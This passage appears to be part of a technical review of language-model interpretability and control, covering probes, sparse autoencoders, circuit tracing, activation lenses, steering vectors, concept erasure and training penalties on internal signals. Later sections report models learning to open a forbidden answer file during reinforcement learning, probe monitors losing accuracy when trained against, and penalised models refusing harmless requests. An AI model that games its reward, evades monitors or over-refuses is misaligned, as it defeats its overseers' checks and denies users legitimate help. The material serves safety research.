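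The experiment doesn't show why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have captured it poorly. The dictionary may also have lacked some of the directions it needed, or represented accidental patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes. The cause matters little to someone who wants to catch harmful requests, because the simpler method worked better and took fewer resources. However, it needed labelled examples, which an autoencoder does not.

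The autoencoders helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from what they had found with the autoencoders.

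Other methods can find such flaws too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoder probes with simple alternatives on a wide range of datasets. It also used other methods to match the autoencoders' apparent successes at detecting accidental patterns and poor data. According to Smith and colleagues, the study rarely found an advantage for autoencoders, and only when many labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data. They also report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found linear probes better at detecting deception. Anthropic's researchers found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology, where the relevant information was spread throughout the prompt.

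Google DeepMind's team responded by giving fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it still expected them to be useful for investigating unexplained failures. It also saw promise in the Matryoshka autoencoder, a variant that had substantially reduced absorption. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* allows that future autoencoders might help people monitor and control models, but argues that most studies used indirect measures and few made rigorous comparisons with standard methods.

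Later work has not removed the doubt. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that the true features are not known, and asks whether trained autoencoders do better than random baselines. The negative results mostly concern tasks where researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. They are weaker evidence against using autoencoders to search for something unexpected, where a linear probe has no labels to learn from.

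### Tracing a circuit

Even a perfect dictionary of features would not show how a model computes one feature from others. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers address this by building a replacement model, in which the MLPs are replaced with more interpretable components called transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces one set of activations.

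Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over every layer ℓ′ up to and including ℓ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The estimate ŷ(ℓ) should match the real output of the MLP at layer ℓ, and the training loss again combines an error term with a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

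These errors accumulate when the replacement model runs on its own. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts for which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back the missing part of each MLP's output as error nodes, which nobody can interpret, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it does not prove that the two models work in the same way.

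An attribution graph shows how the parts of this corrected replacement affect one another. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of feature s and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on that prompt. The edges entering a feature add up to its value before the threshold. If a feature receives 1.2 from one node, 0.5 from another and −0.4 from a third, its total is 1.3.

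The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The researchers remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. They then inspect and label each remaining feature and group those with similar roles. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered the cases they needed, so the simplified diagrams in their papers depend partly on human judgement.

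One example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with 95. The graph showed two kinds of calculation in parallel. One path dealt only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that combination, which promoted sums ending in 5. The other path estimated the size of the answer from features for numbers around 30 and around 59, among others, and promoted sums near 92. Together, the two paths favoured 95.

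The feature for "6 plus 9" is a kind of lookup table, and the researchers explain why the network needs one. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5 by adding separate contributions from the two numbers and applying a threshold. Write f(1, 4) for its value before the threshold when the inputs are 1 and 4, and set the threshold at zero. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

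because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which do not add up to 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations.

To test the graph, the researchers intervened on groups of features in Claude itself, giving each feature the negative of its original value. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed, but the estimate of the answer's size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The 98 could be explained by the model adding 9 to 9 for the last digit, but the same explanation predicts 92 when the features for a number ending in 9 are suppressed,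 and the model answered 91. The interventions are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence about what each one calculates when the other is damaged.

The addition graph and the Dallas example both come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight. Even within a successful case study, a failure to find a mechanism can be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. In one example, a feature for "rabbit" was active before the line began. They found planned words in about half the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

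Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically. They ranked pairs of features by how strongly the graph connected them, then ablated the first feature of each pair in the original model and measured the effect on the second. The ranking by connection strength had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking by measured effect. When they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew substantially from layer to layer, so a long chain of steps in a graph deserves less confidence than a short one.

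Some of the confirmation in individual case studies is guaranteed by the method. The researchers hold part of the network at fixed values during an intervention, and within that part the effects must match the direct connections in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the results, which made it harder to adjust their explanation afterwards.

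Attribution graphs leave out much of what attention does. They show that information moved from one word to another but not why, because they take the attention patterns directly from the original model. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added a method for explaining these patterns through features. Cross-layer transcoders can also make a mechanism look simpler than it is. In one prompt about capitals, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph showed this as a single step. Other researchers can now look for such problems with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program that builds attribution graphs and tests them by intervention.

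### Turning activations into words

Labelling features by hand is slow, and a shortcut is to use the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens takes W_U, the fixed matrix that turns the final activations into token scores, and applies it to activations from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranked list of words and needs no training.

The logit lens can give the wrong word for an early layer because later layers may change how a concept is stored. Suppose a model has two activations and two words, and the final layer maps the first activation to "cat" and the second to "dog". If the layers in between always swap the two activations, an early state of (1, 0) will lead the model to output "dog", but the logit lens gives "cat". The tuned lens corrects for such changes by training a separate map for each layer to match the model's final output. This can hide the steps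 in between, because the map may produce the final answer from an early state before the model has computed it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced another correction, the Jacobian lens. They make a small change to the activations at layer ℓ and calculate how it would affect the final layer's activations at the same position and all later ones. The Jacobian matrix contains these sensitivities. They average it over many positions and a thousand prompts to get a matrix J(ℓ) for each layer, then compute

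lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the cat-and-dog example, J would swap the two activations back and the lens would give "dog". The averaging matters because the researchers want to know which words the activations generally dispose the model to say, now or later, and not just how the model uses them in one sentence.

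The lens can show steps that never appear in the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 and finally 49 in later layers. But a lens always produces a list of words, whether or not they mean anything, and in roughly the first third of the model the lists were mostly uninterpretable. A plausible word may also have nothing to do with the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the readings by changing them.

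The Jacobian lens gives each token its own direction, and the basic test swaps the amounts of activation along two of these directions. If the activations contain 3 units along the "spider" direction and 0.5 along "ant", the researchers change them to 0.5 and 3 and leave the rest unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. After the swap, the model answered 6. Across 50 similar prompts that each required an unstated intermediate fact, swapping that fact for a random alternative produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

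The swap might instead have worked because the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", in which case the researchers would have changed the answer directly, without changing an intermediate step. To test this, they compared the effects of swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

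They also tested whether other representations of the same fact would have worked as well. For 90 prompts, they built a probe for the intermediate fact without using the lens, then split the probe's direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the direction's variation, but swapping it changed the answer to match the swapped-in fact on 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers blocked its indirect effect on the lens part. A probe trained on the whole direction could have been accurate while relying mostly on the part that had less effect on the answer.

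Another experiment shows that a word can appear in the lens without affecting the task the model is doing. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the researchers asked about the passage. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state. The model now answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted. The results were similar across eight passages.

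A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When the model continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the line at about the right place. This requires tracking the line's length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke lines. An empty reading therefore cannot show that the model lacks a piece of information or isn't using it, which seriously limits the lens as a way to rule out a hidden aim.

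The J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the activations that a small set of these word directions can express. They found that it accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. They interpret it as something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access in people, meaning the information a person can report and reason with deliberately, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. The swaps support the functional part of the comparison for several kinds of reasoning, to varying degrees. In a test that replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in various questions, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or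 it may represent them in directions that don't match the corresponding words.

The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders cannot examine in the same way. *J-Space*, a separate article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is a useful check on the method but provides little evidence about the broader claims.

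Other methods produce whole sentences. Barez and colleagues describe Patchscopes, which uses the language model itself to explain its activations, for instance by inserting them into a new prompt that asks for a description. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to put activations into words. Sentences are easier to read than a list of tokens, but the model that writes them may guess from general knowledge. Researchers can check for this by comparing its answers with those of a model that has only the original text, and by changing the activations to see whether the answers change accordingly. To test whether the answers explain behaviour, researchers also have to intervene on the original model, as with any other reading.

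The costs and the strength of the evidence vary considerably:

| Method | Output | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Probability that one chosen property is present | Labelled examples and brief training; very cheap to run | Correlation; nearly perfect at detecting harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B |
| Sparse autoencoder | Strengths of many learned latents, which still need labels | Expensive training, usually for each layer; no labelled examples | Correlation unless researchers intervene on the latents; usually no better than simple probes at classification |
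| Circuit tracing | Graph of the steps behind one output on one prompt | Expensive training of a replacement model, then manual analysis of each prompt | Hypotheses that interventions on the original can confirm; satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |
| Logit lens | Ranked words for each layer and position | No training | Correlation; less reliable in early layers |
| Jacobian lens | Ranked words for each layer and position | Sensitivities averaged over a thousand prompts; no labelled examples | Swaps changed 54–70% of two-step answers as predicted; an empty reading proves little |
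| LatentQA | Answers in sentences | Fine-tuning a language model | Depends on separate checks, because fluent answers may be guesses |

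## Can behaviour be controlled by acting on the internals?

When researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, its answer to a question about the animal's number of legs changed from 8 to 6. One changed answer confirms that the researchers interpreted the representation correctly, but an operator who wants to control the model needs changes that are the intended size, last, and don't affect the rest of its behaviour. Engineers who control aircraft and chemical plants have a precise definition of when such control is possible.

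### Controllability in control theory

Control theory describes a system by its state, a list of numbers x that changes step by step:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The matrix A determines how the state develops on its own. The operator chooses the input u(t) at each step, and B determines which parts of the state the input reaches directly. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. For a state of n numbers, this is true exactly when the matrix

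[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has full rank, which means that its columns include n independent directions. B is the direction in which an input moves the state immediately, AB is where that push has gone one step later, and so on.

If a system's state is two numbers and B = (1, 0), the input acts only on the first number. If A is 0.9 times the identity matrix, then AB = (0.9, 0), which points the same way as B. The matrix [B, AB] therefore has rank 1, and the system is not controllable. The second number shrinks by 10% at every step whatever the operator does.

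Now let A = [[1, 0], [1, 1]], so that the first number is added to the second at each step. Then AB = (1, 1), the rank is 2, and the system is controllable. To get from (0, 0) to (3, 5), the operator applies an input of 5, which gives (5, 0), and then an input of −2, which gives (3, 5). The operator controls both numbers by applying inputs to only one, and researchers hope to do something similar when they change a single layer of a network.

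Reaching a state is easier than staying there. From (3, 5), the second number becomes 8 at the next step, whatever the input. The operator can hold only states whose first number is zero.

### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

The rank test does not apply to a language model, which has no fixed A and B because its layers are nonlinear and its effective behaviour changes with the text. Operators also usually care about a property of the output rather than the exact state. Researchers can still ask which outcomes an operator can reach and from which starting points.

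*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), an open-source toolkit from Apple, treats a conversation as the system to be controlled. The user's messages are the inputs, and a scoring program measures some property of each reply, such as its length. A value of that property is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of messages produces it. The model is controllable on a set of values if all of them are reachable from every opening, though the experiments require only 90% of openings.

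They estimate these sets by sampling. They divide the scale into N bins and ignore any bin that a random conversation hits with a probability below p. To find all the other bins with confidence 1 − δ, they run at least N conversations from each opening, and at least

m = log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With 10 bins, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 51 conversations. The chance that all 51 miss a bin of probability 0.1 is 0.9⁵¹, or about 0.0046, so the chance of missing any of 10 such bins is below 0.05. The calculation requires no assumptions about how the model works.

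In one test, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models to write stories with a given formality score between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model the requested score, the actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples in the first message, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B was not. The models often overshot the target instead of settling on it.

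Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the share of formality scores a model could reach rose steadily with size. But the largest still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for scores picked at random. A model that can produce every level of formality can therefore still be bad at producing the one the user asked for. Results also varied by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers on request, but when asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best image generator was typically off by about 3.5.

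These guarantees apply only to the openings, messages and scoring program that the researchers chose. A better prompt may reach a score that seems unreachable, and a model that passes with friendly openings may fail with hostile ones. The method also treats the model as a black box, so it cannot explain a failure. However, Cheng and colleagues' definitions also allow the input to be a change that an operator makes to the activations.

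### Steering with a vector

The simplest form of steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction that represents a concept, and α sets the strength. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) gives a harmless example with GPT-2, a small early language model. The researchers found vectors that made the model reproduce particular positive and negative reviews, averaged each group, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding the resulting vector steers the model's text towards a positive tone.

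A small calculation shows why α needs care. Suppose a model is completing "The soup was" and gives scores of 2 to "warm", 1 to "lovely" and −2 to "joy". Each unit of α adds 0, 1 and 2 to these scores. After softmax, the probabilities are:

| α | "warm" | "lovely" | "joy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

Moderate steering makes the sentence friendlier. Strong steering produces "The soup was joy", and the model is likely to keep repeating the same word because the software adds the vector at every position.

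*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this pattern mathematically and reports it across several models and concepts. As α increases, the probability of words related to the concept first rises and then falls, and a few words dominate when α is large. The models' general performance was best near α = 0 and worsened in both directions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that stronger steering expressed the concept more clearly, but beyond a certain strength the text became less fluent and followed the user's instructions less well. Moderate strengths gave the best compromise.

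α has no standard value. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), probe directions needed values about 20 times larger than difference-of-means directions to have a similar effect on two small models. On a third model, probe directions worked with values more than 20 times smaller than on the other two. The study also found that surface properties of the text were harder to steer than more abstract concepts.

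A direction that detects a concept well may be the wrong one to push along. Suppose one activation contains the concept plus some unrelated variation, and a second contains only the unrelated variation. The best detector subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel that variation, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first activation, so the direction to push along is (1, 0), which is also the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. Pushing along (1, −1) would needlessly change the second activation too.

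Adding a fixed vector is what engineers call open-loop control, because the software adds the same amount however strong the concept already is. A feedback controller measures the strength first and adds only what is missing. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, built such a controller for robot models that predict both future video and the robot's actions. They treat the layers as time steps and approximate small changes around a typical run by

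δz(ℓ+1) ≈ A(ℓ) δz(ℓ) + B(ℓ) δu(ℓ)

where z is a short summary of the activations at layer ℓ, u is the steering input and δ marks a deviation from the typical run. The equation from control theory therefore returns, but only locally and with different matrices at each layer. The controller chooses inputs that bring the feature close to its target while penalising large interventions.

On one robot model, Cosmos-Policy, this improved performance when cameras were moved, grippers were shifted or images were noisy, and it did better than prompting and several kinds of fixed steering. Hong and colleagues could also roughly predict where steering would work. In Cosmos-Policy and another model, simple directions separated the activations of normal and disturbed runs. In a third, LingBot-VA, such directions hardly separated them, and steering had little effect. Feedback may be harder to apply to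 honesty or obedience in a chatbot, because these are harder to measure than whether a robot has placed two objects in a basket.

### The study in *Science* and the effect of size

In February 2026, *Science* published a study with much broader claims, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, its preprint, describe a method that can find a concept's direction from as few as 64 labelled prompts. At each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor f to recognise the concept from the activations. They then compute

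M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ over the examples

The gradient ∇f(h) is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest at h, so the main direction of M, its top eigenvector, is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive overall. The method uses M to retrain the predictor with more weight on the sensitive directions and repeats this a few times. It then adds the main direction at every layer to steer the model.

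Beaglehole and colleagues steered open models towards different human languages, programming languages, Shakespearean English and particular ratings in product reviews. They also combined concepts, which earlier methods had struggled to do, by adding several vectors together.

The same directions also worked as detectors. On one test for invented claims in answers, a detector reading Llama-3.1-8B's activations was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the much larger GPT-4o acting as a judge. But an ordinary logistic probe on the best single layer reached 92.8%, so almost all of the advantage came from reading activations rather than from the new method. Combining layers helped more when the researchers applied directions learned from question answering to other kinds of text. Plain linear regression rose from 78.6% on the best layer to 84.0% across all layers, while the nonlinear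 predictors added just 0.6 points.

UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* reports that the researchers "observed that newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". This would be good for controllability, since many safety methods get harder as models grow. But UC San Diego also notes that they could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

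Other studies only partly support the finding. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family rose from 5 of 23 in a model with 160 million weights to 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion, with no increase beyond 2.8 billion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found significant steering effects in all five large models it tested, which had 24 to 72 billion weights. In a closer comparison of Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights, it detected no trend with size.

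Two results, however, suggest that steering may not reliably control a model's behaviour. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes an attempt to steer models into answering a factual question wrongly while still solving five simple coding problems. Smaller models did both over a range of steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that Llama-3.3-70B can detect that it has gone off topic and correct itself, even while researchers steer it towards an irrelevant subject during a maths question.

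These results may be compatible. Changing the style of a text leaves the task intact, while a false answer or an irrelevant subject conflicts with the rest of the model's activations. A larger model may represent concepts more clearly, which makes them easier to steer, but it may also have more ways to detect the conflict. If so, steering would become better at choosing between acceptable answers as models grow, but worse at overriding what a model has inferred. That could make it harder for researchers to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested.

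### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

An operator who wants a friendlier tone can ask for it in the prompt or fine-tune the model, so steering needs to be compared with both methods. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, makes this comparison by scoring how well a model works a given concept into its answers. Its subtitle gives the result for one popular tool: "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Each feature from a sparse autoencoder comes with a direction that can be used for steering, but researchers still have to pick the right feature out of thousands.

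In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this choice explains much of the poor result. When they used labelled examples to select and label features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. This partly restores the case for steering with autoencoders, but an operator who has labelled examples could also use fine-tuning or a difference of means.

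*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* found that well-calibrated steering can beat prompting on broad targets, because the steering strength, α, can be adjusted in a way that a prompt cannot. On these targets, a few examples in the prompt captured most of the available improvement. On narrow targets, adding more examples helped less and sometimes made results worse. Steering is therefore most attractive when an operator wants to increase or decrease some general quality, and least attractive when the request is easy to put into words.

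### Editing facts and erasing concepts

Steering works only while the software is adding the vector, so developers have to alter the weights to make a change last. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that train only a chosen subset of weights and freeze the rest. For a single fact, that subset may be a few weights in an MLP. Some researchers regard an MLP as a dictionary in which a pattern in the activations is the key and the associated information that the MLP outputs is the value.

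The algebra of the simplest possible edit shows what can go wrong. Suppose a weight matrix W turns the key k, for a company's head office, into the value Wk, which is the old address. To make it return a new value v*, set

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying out confirms that W′k = v*. But the edit also changes the output for any other key q that overlaps with k. If q has the same length as k and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, q's output shifts by 30% of the change made to k's output. The output for a key at right angles to k stays the same.

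Overlap between keys helps an edit carry over to reworded questions, but it also lets the edit affect other facts. If a reworded question produces a key with a cosine of 0.6 to the edited one, only 60% of the edit is applied, and the model may still give the old address. If the key for another company's head office has a cosine of 0.3, part of the new address leaks into that fact. Superposition would make some leakage likely. A fair test of an edit therefore includes reworded questions, consequences of the new fact, and neighbouring facts that should stay the same.

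Concept erasure aims to remove a whole concept, such as an applicant's gender, from the information available to later layers. The simplest method subtracts the activations' component along one direction of length 1:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

A more thorough method, LEACE, changes the activations so that their average is the same with and without the concept. A linear probe then can't detect the concept, but a nonlinear probe still might. For example, let the concept x and another feature c each be 1 or −1, and let the two activations be c and xc. When x = 1, the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When x = −1, they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0) and no straight line separates them, but the product of the two activations is always x.

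*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a similar result in an image model. The researchers trained the model to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, and applied LEACE at layer 9 to erase information about the background. Linear probes at that layer then did little better than guessing, but a nonlinear probe still identified the background almost perfectly, and within two layers linear probes could read it again. LEACE had made the background unreadable to linear probes at layer 9 without removing the information from the model.

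### Internal signals as part of training

A third possibility is to leave the concept in place and train the model not to act on it. Fel and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

total loss = task loss + λω

Here ω measures how far the model violates a rule about its internal concepts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A rule can concern expression, meaning what the model produces, or reliance, meaning what it bases a decision on. Under a reliance rule, for example, a system that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender as long as the score does not depend on it.

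To penalise reliance on the concept, the researchers measure how the output score s responds to the concept's direction v. A simple measure is ∇s·v, the rate at which s changes along v. If the score is 2 × bird + 3 × background, and v is the background direction, the measure is 3. Penalising its square, 9, pushes the background's coefficient towards zero but not the bird's.

On the bird photographs, ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, because the model could succeed in training by using only the background. Penalties at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. The researchers supplied the missing information with 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and calculated the background's direction from them as a difference of means. The direction mattered more than the exact penalty. When most of the model was kept fixed, the difference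 of means gave about 90% accuracy and the direction from a logistic probe about 80%. This fits the distinction between detecting a concept and pushing along its direction.

They also tried the method on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects. Training the open model OLMo 3 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made it more sycophantic, although a language model acting as a judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. A penalty on reliance held sycophancy near its earlier level, and the model kept most of its gains from training. This worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights.

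The penalty needs a known concept, but people do not always have to name it. In another experiment, a model was trained to recognise a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and every training patient with the condition also had a chest drain. An AI agent inspected the features of a sparse autoencoder and picked out those that looked like irrelevant cues. Ordinary training reached 33.3% accuracy on the worst group, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Some penalties based on the agent's choices matched or exceeded the balanced result. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so small differences mean little. Still, the experiment is a practical use of sparse autoencoders on a problem where the unwanted cue is not labelled.

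### Penalising a look at the answer file

Goodfire's most relevant experiment for coding agents gave a model a forbidden shortcut. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion weights, on a number puzzle called Countdown. The model had to open a file of numbers and combine them arithmetically to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A second file contained the exact target, but the instructions prohibited opening it.

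The training method, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt each task many times and makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A correct answer on the nth try earned

r = 0.8 + 0.2/n

and failure earned nothing. A model that found the answer on its first try therefore earned 1, and one that needed two tries earned 0.9. Opening the forbidden file was the obvious way to succeed at once. There was also a permitted way, because the target was always the lowest number in the range, and the model could learn this from experience.

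To make the penalty, the researchers used a probe that distinguished forbidden from permitted file access in the activations at layer 19. In a variant, they used a difference of means from unrelated software tasks with honest and dishonest solutions. They took the highest reading s in each attempt, rescaled it to show how far it was above or below the average of a group of 32 attempts, and changed the reward to

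r′ = r − 0.4s

They lowered the factor below 0.4 when rewards within the group varied less than at the start. Suppose one attempt opens the file and succeeds on the first try, with s = 1.5, while another succeeds honestly on the second try, with s = −0.5. Subtracting 0.4s changes their rewards from 1 and 0.9 to 0.4 and 1.1, so training favours the honest attempt.

Fel and colleagues compared several training methods, each with three random seeds. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalising a random direction had the same result, which shows that the choice of direction mattered, not just the presence of a penalty. Discarding every attempt that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. With the penalties based on internal readings, the model almost stopped opening the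 file within about ten updates, and by the end it solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly.

"Honestly" has a narrow meaning here, since it includes success through the regularity in the targets, which is itself a quirk of the environment. The experiment shows that the model learned to obey a particular prohibition, but it provides less evidence about whether the model would avoid shortcuts in general.

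The researchers then gave the trained models, none of which had trained on chess, 512 chess puzzles with a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it opened the file in 99%. The models trained with a penalty opened it in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly. In the version with the best result, a separate, unchanging model, Qwen3.6-35B, read and scored the attempts.

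### Does the monitor survive the training?

The standard objection to training against a monitor is that the monitor can become uninformative. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that some simple probes became unreliable during training. Amodei advised keeping interpretability results out of the training of production models because of this risk.

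Fel and colleagues accept that the problem is real but do not think it is a reason to avoid such training altogether. They argue that the changes follow predictably from the training objective and leave traces that a suitable monitor can detect. They also point out that existing training can weaken monitors indirectly, for example when developers adjust rewards after observing misconduct.

The evidence is fairly strong for the models tested. The Countdown experiment compared using a probe's reading only as a score with also letting training adjust the activations directly to lower that score. With direct adjustment, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% by update 150, where guessing would give 50%. Without direct adjustment, it stayed between 87% and 90%. In all cases, a new linear probe trained on the changed model reached 97–98%. On sycophancy, too, the original direction became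 a slightly worse detector, while a newly trained linear probe was still perfectly accurate.

But a new probe needs labelled examples of the misconduct, and the operator has to know that the old one no longer works. The test also used attempts recorded from the original model, which the researchers ran through the trained model to obtain its activations. It shows that a probe can still detect those recorded violations from the trained model's activations, but not that it would catch a new kind of violation by the trained model itself, which by then almost never opened the file.

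Keeping one monitor out of training would give a more independent check, but only if it relies on different evidence from the monitors used in training. Two probes for the same concept at the same layer, for example, may fail together.

### What would count as reliable control

A reliable method must have a large enough effect for its intended use. Opening a forbidden file in 0.4% of tasks is a great improvement on 99%, but an agent that performs 10,000 such tasks a day would still open the file about 40 times a day. Even a perfect result on 512 puzzles wouldn't prove that the rate is zero, since a model with a true rate of 0.6% would pass them all about 5% of the time. For behaviour that should be adjustable, such as formality, the method must also produce the amount the operator requests, and the Qwen models did badly at this.

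General benchmarks can miss side effects. Fel and colleagues used an internal reward to train two models, with seven and eight billion weights, to give fewer harmful answers. The average harmfulness score fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, and the models kept at least 95% of their general performance. But they refused 14–20% of harmless requests in a test for excessive caution. With longer training, their answers degenerated into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored well on harmlessness. Penalties can also fall on honest work. In another experiment with probe penalties, *hacktrace* (2026) found that early in training, in a setting with conflicting tests, 2.6% of honest successful attempts received a probe score of at least 0.5.

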